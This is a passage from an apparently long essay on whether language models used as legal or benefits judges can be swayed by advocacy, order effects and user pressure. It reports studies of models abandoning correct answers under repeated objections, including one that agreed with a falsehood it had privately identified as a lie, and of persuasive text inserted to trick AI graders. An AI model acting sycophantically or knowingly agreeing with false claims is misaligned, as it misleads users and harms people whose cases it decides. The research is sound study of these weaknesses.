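Some evidence suggests that the advocate's quality also matters. *Leveling the Odds*, by Miller, Keith and Holmes, examined asylum decisions on the merits from 1990 to 2010. Good lawyers evened the odds against the government, while applicants with poor lawyers did worse than those with none. This bears more directly on the capture worry than comparing people with and without lawyers does. But good lawyers can be choosier about clients, and their advantage may come from finding witnesses that poor lawyers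 miss rather than from better argument.

*Representing Immigrants*, a study of hearings about release from detention, found that detainees with lawyers submitted more documents, made more affirmative arguments for release and kept more closely to what was legally relevant. They also did better than those without lawyers, but the study found no evidence that these contributions to the merits explained why. Such evidence would have made the worry about presentation much weaker. The advantage could come from the quality of the advocacy, the lawyers' choice of clients or the judge's respect for a fellow professional. Counting documents and arguments also doesn't measure how good they were, and one decisive letter from an employer may be worth more than ten from friends.

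The effect of a lawyer also depends on the judge. *Represented but Unequal* found that it was larger before female judges, before more experienced judges and during Democratic administrations. Judges differed mainly in how they decided cases with lawyers, while people without lawyers fared about equally badly before all of them. This could be because some judges are better at recognising a good argument, or because they are more easily impressed by one.

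An earlier randomised trial, which Greiner and Pattanayak trust, found a large effect that the choice of cases can't explain. In New York City's housing court, poor tenants who got lawyers through a programme did significantly better than tenants without them. The Boston result is therefore not a reason to dismiss every other finding that lawyers make a difference. A lawyer seems likely to matter more where the other side has one, the law is complicated and the judge relies on the parties to find the facts.

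### The human standard

Human institutions already suffer from capture, and the best-documented kind doesn't depend on skilled argument. Richer owners in Cook County got more assessment reductions mainly because more of them appealed. Replacing the Board of Review with an impartial machine that ignored rhetoric would leave most of that gap in place if the machine still reviewed only the assessments that owners appealed. A machine that gave slightly too much weight to good prose but reviewed every assessment, including those nobody contested, might well produce a fairer tax roll.

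The evidence on skilled argument is much less settled. Representatives did worse than ordinary people before one ombudsman until a fee changed which cases the representatives brought. Offers of good student lawyers made little detectable difference in Boston, but lawyers made a large difference in New York's housing court. None of these studies changed only how a case was presented while keeping its facts and reasons the same, so they don't measure how much presentation sways human decision-makers. There is no better reason to assume that it has no effect than to assume that its effect is large.

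A fair comparison would measure a machine against the particular human process it might replace, including who appeals under that process. A model that gave people with lawyers a ten-point advantage would make the Boston hearings worse but might improve immigration court. The comparison should also separate the advantage of supplying a missing medical report from the advantage of writing more skillfully. Researchers can test this with a language model by submitting the same case a hundred times and changing only the advocate, but this is very difficult with human judges, who can't forget a case and hear it again from a worse advocate.

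## How far can advocates sway a language model acting as judge?

Suttle and Lillis, a legal scholar and a computer scientist in Ireland, ran the most direct test so far of whether skilled argument sways a language model acting as judge. They had some models argue real appeals before others and counted how often the better advocate won.

The set-up is close to current practice. In *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article for the Law Society of Ireland's magazine, the American Arbitration Association's chief technology officer says the idea behind its AI Arbitrator is to "let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate the output. If the human mostly validates, a model that favours the better advocate will favour whoever can afford one.

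### Fifteen cases, four advocates, twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted hard questions, on which competent lawyers disagree, because a good judge should answer an easy question correctly whatever the advocates say. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The American cases came from a collection in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which used a model to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument. Suttle and Lillis prepared the other ten in the same way.

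The four advocates were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers picked them because early trials suggested they differed in skill. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

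The judges were 20 configurations of large and small language models. Most shared a model with another configuration and differed only in how much it could reason before answering. Six used large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, six used smaller, cheaper models from the same companies, and eight used open-weight models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. Open-weight models matter here because a court or agency can run them on its own computers and keep its files private. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, then had to name the winner. The arguments came from two different advocates, randomly assigned to sides. The experiment had about 24,000 trials, or 1,200 per judge.

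### From a win rate to a score

Random assignment keeps the merits from favouring any advocate, since each one argues the stronger side of a case about as often as the weaker side. A judge who ignored the arguments would therefore give every advocate about half the wins. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half. For two advocates who win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* contests against each other,

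pairwise persuadability = |*m₁* − *m₂*| ÷ 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, which is the gap between 75% and 50%. The score runs from 0, when the advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. *Population persuadability* is the average score over all six pairings of the four advocates, weighted by the number of contests in each.

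A score of 0.25 is a large effect for the people in the case. The average party before this judge wins 75% of the time with the better advocate and 25% of the time if the two sides swap advocates, a difference of 50 percentage points, or twice the score.

The score depends on both the judge and the advocates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses the same kind of win rate to rate the debaters instead of the judge, with every debater arguing both sides. If Suttle and Lillis had replaced GPT-4o with a stronger advocate, the same judges might all have scored lower. Comparisons between their 20 judges are fair because all of them read the same pairs of arguments, but a score of 0.10 is hard to interpret without knowing which advocates wrote those arguments.

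Chance also inflates the scores slightly. Each average rests on about 100 contests per pairing, and even a judge who ignored the arguments would typically miss a 50–50 split by about four wins. Because the formula discards the direction of the miss, such a judge would score about 0.04 on average instead of zero.

### The better advocate usually won

All 20 judges departed from an even split by more than chance can explain. Averaged across pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table gives results for seven judges when the advocates had seen only the facts.

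| Judge | Average score over all pairings | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.103 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.110 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 0.185 | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.195 | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 72% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 63% |

The large commercial models did better than most, but still not well. When Claude Sonnet judged the most unequal pairing of advocates, a party won about 27% of the time with the weaker advocate and about 73% with the stronger one. When DeepSeek judged without reasoning, the figures were about 10% and 90%, so the facts and the law made very little difference to who won.

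Earlier research had found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis found only mixed support for this. GPT-5 nano, one of the weakest models in their experiment, had the lowest average score, meaning it was swayed the least, even with its reasoning set to the minimum. Magistral, a small model from Mistral, was level with GPT-5.1.

### Firm or confused?

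A judge can get a low score by forming a view of the case and sticking to it. But a judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one will also get a low score, as will one who tosses a coin or always picks the party named first. None of these judges favours the better advocate, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The order has no legal significance, yet reversing it changed the winner in 11% of contests with Gemini as judge and 58% with GPT-5 nano. Choosing winners at random would have changed the result in about half. Eight of the 20 judges leaned consistently towards one position, three towards the first party and five towards the second. GPT-5 nano chose the first party 51% of the time, so it had no such lean, but its answers in individual cases were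 close to arbitrary.

Some of these changes would have happened without any reversal, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three older models 500 hard legal questions, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They compare this with a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his job after settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little unfair, because a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the considerations differently. That might be acceptable from a legal scholar, but it means a party can lose a case because of which run they got.

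Suttle and Lillis checked for this by asking their judges to decide the cases without any arguments, and concluded that the order of the parties matters well beyond ordinary instability. That seems right for Claude Sonnet. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its outcomes. The conclusion is less clear for Gemini, which gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its outcomes, but two identical runs could disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, so the order might have had no effect.

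Speaking order also affects human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judging debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap implies speaking order decided at least a fifth of the outcomes, which would put these people somewhere in the middle of the 20 models.

### One side at a time

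The best check on the low scores came from *one-sided* trials, in which only one party argues. A judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, and the researchers recorded whether its answer changed. In one version, the judge saw the argument with no sign that it had already decided the case. In another, the argument was the next message in a conversation that already contained the judge's answer.

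In the table, the figures for reversing the order come from the two-sided contests. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by the time of these follow-up tests, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed by a one-sided argument | Answer changed by the same kind of argument, own earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
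| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5.1 and Magistral had almost identical scores when both sides argued, but a single argument changed 17% of GPT-5.1's answers and 86% of Magistral's. Because nearly any argument could change Magistral's answer, two opposing arguments more or less cancelled out, and its score looked respectable. GPT-5 nano shows the same pattern. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the small models scored low because they were bad at telling arguments apart, while the large commercial ones relied at least partly on their own analysis. The evidence for this is good, so nobody should choose a model on the two-sided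 score alone.

Resistance to a single argument did not fully carry over to contests between two advocates, though. Claude Sonnet changed only 11% of its answers when it read a strong argument against them, but in its most unequal two-sided pairing, the stronger advocate won 73% of the time. Even if that advocate won every contest in which it argued for the result Claude Sonnet would have reached anyway, it must have won about 46% of the others to reach 73% overall. A strong argument was apparently about four times as effective against Claude Sonnet's own view when another advocate defended that view badly. The same calculation gives a similar gap for GPT-5.1.

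These figures come from separate experiments with roughly a hundred trials each, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error. One explanation is that a poor argument harms a position more than silence does, because the judge treats it as the best argument available. Another is that a model given two arguments grades how well each is argued and neglects the question of who should win the case. Either would hurt people who represent themselves against a professional, because a model might find the right answer from the file and then abandon it after reading their argument.

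A benefits appeal is usually more like the one-sided trial, since nobody argues against the claimant, but she is also addressing a system that has already refused her. If that system is a language model and she appeals in the same conversation, the last column of the table is the closest match. There, Claude Sonnet changed its answer in 55% of trials instead of 11%, and Claude Haiku in 88% instead of 29%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the rise to *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with the person addressing it regardless of the merits. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen did the opposite and defended their earlier answers.

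This is the clearest evidence in the study of a model moving for a bad reason. The facts, the legal question and the source of the arguments were the same in both versions, and only the record of an earlier answer differed. That record tells a judge nothing about who ought to win. A claimant before Claude Haiku would do much better by replying to its refusal than by starting again, and a claimant before GPT-5.1 would do slightly worse. (Whether flattery or a sad story would help either of them is a separate question, which other researchers have tested.)

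### Better reasons or better prose

The stronger advocate might win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, or by making the same points as its opponent but putting them better. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to tell these two explanations apart, but none was conclusive.

Half of the arguments came from advocates who had read a summary of what the real lawyers said. Most of those lawyers were leading professionals, and each side had convinced at least one appeal judge. If GPT-4o lost because it overlooked good points, the summary should have helped it catch up. When GPT-4o argued against itself, the version with the summary won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on which of four judges heard the case. GPT-5.1 gained less, winning 51% to 59% of the time. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so the judges were responding at least partly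 to legal substance.

But the gap between strong and weak advocates hardly closed when all of them had the summary. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate's win rate went from 73% to 75% with Claude Sonnet as judge, fell from 72% to 68% with GPT-5.1, and stayed at about 90% with DeepSeek. So knowing the professionals' points explains little of the difference. The rest could come from choosing the best points to fit into 300 words, connecting them logically, or writing better prose. A good judge might reasonably reward the first two.

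The researchers also compared the three countries. Models are trained on far more American law than Irish law, so an advocate model should be able to make more substantive arguments in an American case. Most judges were more persuadable on the American cases than on the Irish ones, which fits the idea that judges respond to substance. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons, and with five cases per country it could easily be due to the particular cases. Each pairing's score also comes from only about 33 contests, so a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0.07 by luck, and many of the Irish scores are barely higher.

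The kind of argument also seemed to matter. Suttle and Lillis used a model to label every submission and found that those resting mainly on the text of the law did better than those resting mainly on its purpose. But lawyers often turn to purpose when the text is against them, so, as Suttle and Lillis point out, the purpose arguments may have failed because the cases were weak. The result may therefore be less discouraging than it looks for the claimant who can walk 60 metres, whose best argument is about what the distance test is for. GPT-5.1 did, however, rely on purpose much less than the other advocates, making it the main argument in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the rest.

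Longer arguments had no consistent advantage. The four Qwen judges favoured whoever made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured whoever made fewer. These last results are shaky because separate points are hard to count. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions and agreed on the number in only one.

Finally, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from random guessing. When law graduates agree so little about which argument is better, it is hard to say that a model was wrong to pick the other one. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the models had. But neither put GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The models evidently reacted to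 something in its arguments that the graduates missed or didn't mind.

None of these tests presented the same reasons in better and worse prose, which is necessary to measure the effect of presentation. Suttle and Lillis say they cannot tell how much of the persuasion was due to content and how much to form.

### What the experiment can't settle

The appeal judges disagreed about every one of these cases, so there is no accepted answer to check the models against. A model that changed its decision after reading GPT-5.1's arguments may have moved from a worse decision to a better one, or the reverse, or between two defensible ones. Most decisions about benefits or insurance are easier. A model that changes its decision on a question that split the Irish Supreme Court may be consistent when a specialist's report gives a distance of 30 metres and the rule specifies 50. This experiment can't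 establish that, because it included no easy cases. Its 24,000 runs also used only 15 cases, which limits their variety.

The test also had no panel of human judges. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether the models are more or less persuadable than real judges, and that finding out would mean experimenting on judges. On cases this close, a human judge might also side with the better advocate 70% of the time. The data therefore don't fully support the Legal Futures headline, *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. Suttle told the outlet that advocacy should not affect outcomes to this extent, and it is hard to disagree when a model sides with one advocate nine times in ten. For the models nearer 60% or 70%, a court would need to know how persuadable the human judges they would replace are.

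According to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026), the researchers want developers to measure and disclose persuadability before any court or agency uses a model. This is sensible, but a single published score could mislead. GPT-5 nano would have the best score, but a buyer would also need the one-sided results and the effect of reversing the order, for the kinds of cases the agency decides and the exact version it will run. The version matters because a model can become unavailable, as Gemini 3 Pro did midway through this study.

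All the main trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated them on the much more capable models the companies have released since. In the one-sided trials, the strongest models were the hardest to sway, which gives some reason to expect newer ones to be firmer. But the same models still favoured the better advocate when both sides argued, so greater capability may not remove that effect.

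In the closest study, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), Wu had 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, play jurors of varying political views in 500 invented criminal cases. The models judged the cases with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. For most models, the statement left about 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged. When verdicts changed, they often became harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient in 8% of cases after the statement and more severe in 14%. GPT-5.5 was more lenient in 9% and more severe in 9%, which random variation between runs could also produce.

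This suggests that newer models don't simply yield to whoever speaks to them. But the defendants' statements were largely emotional appeals, and the models were imitating jurors with strong opinions, which differs from deciding an appeal on the law. Wu also compared having a statement with having none. Even if most statements have no effect on a model, how well the defendant's lawyer wrote them could still matter in the cases where they do.

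## Do language models respond to merits or to pressure?

The appeals Suttle and Lillis used had no agreed right answers. Other researchers avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, or by changing a feature of a case that plainly shouldn't affect the result.

### Persuading a marker

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models from 2023 to 2025 mark mathematics solutions. They took up to 100 problems from each of six test sets, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes, and checked the results by hand. The models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of added persuasion: flattery, a plea of hardship, a reminder of the effort involved, an expert's endorsement, a claim that most people agreed, a claim that the marker had approved similar work before, and a suggestion that a model built to value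 logic would naturally agree. These additions didn't change the mathematics, so any change in the mark came from the wording.

The paper's main results cover four of the models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (2024). Claiming that the marker had approved similar work raised the average mark by about 3% overall, with increases in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. The plea of hardship lowered it by about 1% overall, with increases in only 7 combinations. The largest increase from a single technique was 8%, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the marker. Two techniques together raised the marks given by the smaller Qwen model by as much as 10.6%.

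Hwang and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is vulnerable to persuasion. That is fair for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o gave the persuasive version a lower average mark in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and test set. Adding a claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's average mark on all six test sets. They think an ideal marker would penalise manipulation like this. That may be right in an examination, but a disability claimant may plead hardship because she is in hardship, and if a model marked her down for saying so, presentation would also be affecting the result.

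The effects of persuasion were also small compared with the models' ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these wrong solutions more than 4 out of 5 on average without any persuasion. Partial credit is reasonable for a solution with one slip, but a weak claim would probably gain more from a model overlooking the claim's flaws than from flattery.

Even if an agency filtered flattery and pleas out of an appeal before a model read it, it couldn't filter out explanations, which may sway the model just as much. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the models' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

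Letting the model check the facts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model had to judge whether another system had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But when a note from a supposed expert falsely suggested that the job had failed, the model deferred to the note and marked the work as a failure. A benefits file often contains an earlier official's opinion, which could likewise lead a model to rule against a claimant whose evidence it has already confirmed.

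### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects how language models judge guilt. The researchers used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The models read the passages in one order or the other and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, they also gave an interim rating after the first passage. Each model made 720 final ratings, which the researchers compared with results from an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

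| Who rated the cases | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference | Difference with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

People and models alike gave more weight to whatever they read last. This order effect was somewhat larger in GPT-4o than in people, and clearly smaller in the newer GPT-5.2. Giving an interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating by 0.7 points in one order and 1.3 in the other. Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. These instructions had little consistent benefit, though telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about a third of a point.

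An appeal normally arrives after the refusal, so a model that reads a file in date order would read the claimant's evidence last. The bias toward later text might therefore help her, but it would still be unfair, because a claimant who sent the same evidence with her original form would not get the same advantage.

### Unmoved by sympathy

Other tests suggest models can be harder to sway than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had used with 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, but GPT-4o gave more weight to precedent, as law students had in the same experiment. Even when Posner and Saran explicitly told it to consider sympathy, it dismissed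 sympathetic details as legally irrelevant.

Whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge depends on how one views the judges' behavior. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that experienced judges may depart from strict rules because they have learned when the rules produce injustice. But the defendant's likeability had no legal bearing on this appeal, so ignoring it seems right. The failed instructions are more troubling because some benefit rules require officials to consider hardship, and a model that cannot do so when told to would apply those rules badly.

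GPT-4o's reaction to sympathy fits its marking of mathematics, where pleas of hardship lowered its marks on five of the six test sets. It also fits a larger comparison by Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, had to judge whether each reply would change the author's view, and they gave emotional appeals less weight than the authors did. (This tests resemblance to people rather than sound judgement, since people change their minds for bad reasons too.)

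Models can also resist good arguments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,756 arguments on different sides of various claims and asked models to rate how persuasive they were. Models rated a bare assertion that agreed with their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against those beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Some of the claims were harmful or false, and one might want a model to resist arguments for those. But the same bias appeared when models marked essays and judged debates. A claimant could lose because her argument about a rule's purpose conflicts with a model's beliefs about welfare, and she would have no way of knowing that this was why.

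### Two rates

Whether a decision-maker benefits from listening to argument depends on how often it abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. The *abandonment rate* is the share of its initially right answers that argument overturns. The *correction rate* is the share of its initially wrong answers that argument puts right. (*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls similar measures regressive and progressive sycophancy, but correcting a mistake is hardly sycophantic.)

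Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases before hearing any argument, and argument leads it to correct half of its 20 errors. If it also abandons 10% of its right answers, it gains 10 cases and loses 8, and ends up right in 82. If it abandons 20%, it loses 16 and ends up right in only 74, which is worse than if it had heard no argument.

In general, if *a* is the share of cases the judge gets right at first, *y* its abandonment rate and *c* its correction rate, then

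accuracy after argument = *a* × (1 − *y*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The judge in the example breaks even if it abandons 12.5% of its right answers. A judge that is initially right in 95 cases and corrects half of the other 5 breaks even at only 2.6%, because it has many more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix. As models become more accurate, they have to become much firmer for argument to help.

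The relevant starting accuracy is the model's accuracy in the cases people contest. In the earlier example of an agency with 10,000 refusals, 200 of the 290 appeals came from people it had wrongly refused. If one model had made all the refusals and also heard the appeals, it would start with 90 right answers out of 290. Correcting half of its errors would add 100 right answers, which is more than it would lose by giving way on all 90 correct refusals. But this calculation gives equal weight to paying someone who doesn't qualify and refusing someone who does, and a legislature might weigh the two differently.

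Most published measurements combine the two rates into a single *flip rate*, the share of answers that a model changes. Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* how misleading this can be. They tested 11 commercial models by adding one line of pushback after an answer and comparing the result with the same conversation without that line. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers.

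When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite challenges. When it showed its working, it nearly always reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Disagreement made Sonnet more accurate and Haiku less accurate, although both changed many answers.

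### Repeated disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who keep arguing after losing an argument with a chatbot. Another model played a user who was sure of something false. It read each reply, chose a tactic and wrote a new objection, up to 24 times. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held out through ten objections, but then agreed with the user. In its reasoning before that last reply, it had identified agreeing as a lie.

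The table gives abandonment rates calculated from results on 100 questions of this kind, excluding the few each model got wrong at the start.

| Model | After 4 objections | After 9 objections | After 24 objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 61% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 74% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 93% | 97% |

These are very high rates for recent models. If the judge who is right in 80 cases abandoned correct answers as often as GPT-5.6 Terra did after four objections, it would have to correct about 94% of its errors to break even. The experiment has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and scored the replies, including its own, though a person who checked a sample of these conversations agreed with the scoring 86% of the time. Few agencies would let anyone object 24 times, so the first column is the most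 relevant to appeals. The simulated user was always wrong, so the test measures only how often models abandon correct answers, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

Emotional appeals worked best. Across these conversations and a second set about stereotypes, the models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 22% of plain disagreements and 20% of fallacious arguments that appealed to logic. This seems to contradict the findings about sympathy, but GPT-4o read about a sympathetic defendant in a file, whereas these models were talking to the person who was upset. The results may also differ because the models do. Still, the comparison suggests that an agency should worry more about emotional pressure in a live chat than in a written appeal.

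Simple challenges seem to do more harm than good. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested short factual questions and found that challenges with no content made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar imbalance when a model learned other models' answers. Unanimous wrong answers increased its mistakes much more than unanimous right answers increased its corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on arithmetic because a model can redo a sum, but it can't recalculate a fact it has misremembered or a claimant's walking distance.

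### Soft and rigid at once

The same language model can change its answers too easily under pressure and also fail to change them when given good reasons. This can happen if its answers depend too much on who is speaking and on its prior beliefs, and too little on what the speaker has shown.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that the same small models sometimes gave up right answers under pressure and sometimes kept wrong ones despite evidence. When a model had answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it evidence for the right answer, presented in the same words as either a reference note or the user's own opinion. Google's Gemma 3 4B abandoned half of its right answers when pressed without evidence. It corrected 60% of its wrong answers when the evidence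 was presented as a reference note, but only 45% when it was presented as the user's opinion. All four models in the study had lower average correction rates when the evidence was attributed to the user.

A claimant is nearly always in the user's position. If a larger model behaved like Gemma, she might get further by asking "are you sure?" than by explaining, in her own words, what happens after she walks 60 metres. She would also do better if her doctor explained it. It is reasonable to trust a doctor somewhat more, but Ma and colleagues kept the wording the same and named no expert.

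Training probably explains part of this. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), earlier researchers traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Others found that models are overconfident in their first answer and then overreact when someone contradicts it. The overconfidence seems to depend on whether a model is treating the answer as its own. In an experiment from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models no longer tended to stick with an earlier answer when they were told that a different model had given it.

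Written reasons can make a wrong answer harder to shift. Huang and Zhang inserted wrong results into a conversation as Claude Sonnet 4.6's own earlier answers, then challenged them. The model was less likely to drop a wrong result when it came with a full calculation containing one error than when it appeared alone. It still corrected many of these errors, and the experiment covered a small set of sums. But agencies are supposed to give reasons when they refuse people, and wrong reasons might make a model that rereads its own refusal less likely to reverse it.

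### Instructions and training

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open-weight models what other models had answered, and instructed them to decide on the merits and leave their own answer only for a reason they could name. On a broad multiple-choice test, this instruction cut the share of right answers that the models gave up by about 5 percentage points, but it also cut the share of errors they corrected by about 11. Four other instructions involved much the same trade-off. The instructions changed how strongly the models favoured their own answers in general, but did little to help them tell when the other models were right.

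Such a trade can still be worth making. The most effective instruction preserved an extra 7.9% of right answers but lost corrections on 15.3% of wrong ones. At those rates, a judge who starts out right in 80 of 100 cases would keep about six more right answers and miss about three corrections, while one who starts out right in only 50 would become less accurate overall. But every missed correction would fall on someone whose case the judge had got wrong the first time, so a benefits agency might reject the trade even when it improves overall accuracy.

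Asking the models to work through the question before answering was the only method that improved both rates, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often derive the answer. In those subjects, the models kept 7 percentage points more of the right answers and corrected 10 points more of the errors. The method made no clear difference in subjects that depended on recall. This is encouraging for appeals about how a rule applies to agreed facts, which a model may be able to work out, but not for disputes about the facts.

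Training can do more than instructions. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies, some trying to persuade and others accepting or resisting, and the conversation branched from each one. They scored each reply by how many right answers appeared in it and in the branches that followed. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using as many examples where the better reply gave way as where it held firm.

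Before this training, Llama 3.1 70B got 73% of a set of trivia questions right, but only 40% after someone asked whether it was sure. After the training, it got 73% right both times. Across three models, accuracy on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion in equal parts rose from 49% to 64%. A model trained only to resist persuasion also stopped giving in when challenged, but it resisted good corrections too.

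Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model trained this way changes its answer when it already assigns the alternative a higher probability. That works well for trivia, because the right answer was often in the model's training data. It would work much less well for an appeal based on a claimant's medical report, because the training data wouldn't include how far she can walk.

Later results have also been mixed. Ma and colleagues trained four models to hold firm under pressure and to accept evidence, using four sets of questions for each. Models improved at both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Training only for firmness could make a model much worse at correcting its errors. On one set, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of errors it corrected fell by about 50. The researchers also found that many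 of the same components inside the models were involved in giving way to pressure and in accepting evidence, which may be why it is hard to suppress one without the other. These were small models, and the companies that make the largest ones may have better methods.

Those companies have published their aims. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and act, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence and avoid sycophancy. It also sets a few absolute limits that Claude should keep even when an argument for crossing one seems compelling. Claude may admit that the argument is interesting and still refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, allows a model to sympathise with a user's view on a factual question but not to change its position merely to agree.

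Both documents describe roughly the right disposition, but the results from Tang and colleagues suggest that the companies have not yet achieved it. Neither company wrote its document with benefit appeals in mind, so an agency that used one of these models would still have to tell it whether to treat the 50-metre test as an absolute limit or as a rule whose meaning claimants can dispute.

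## What happens when AI writes the appeals?

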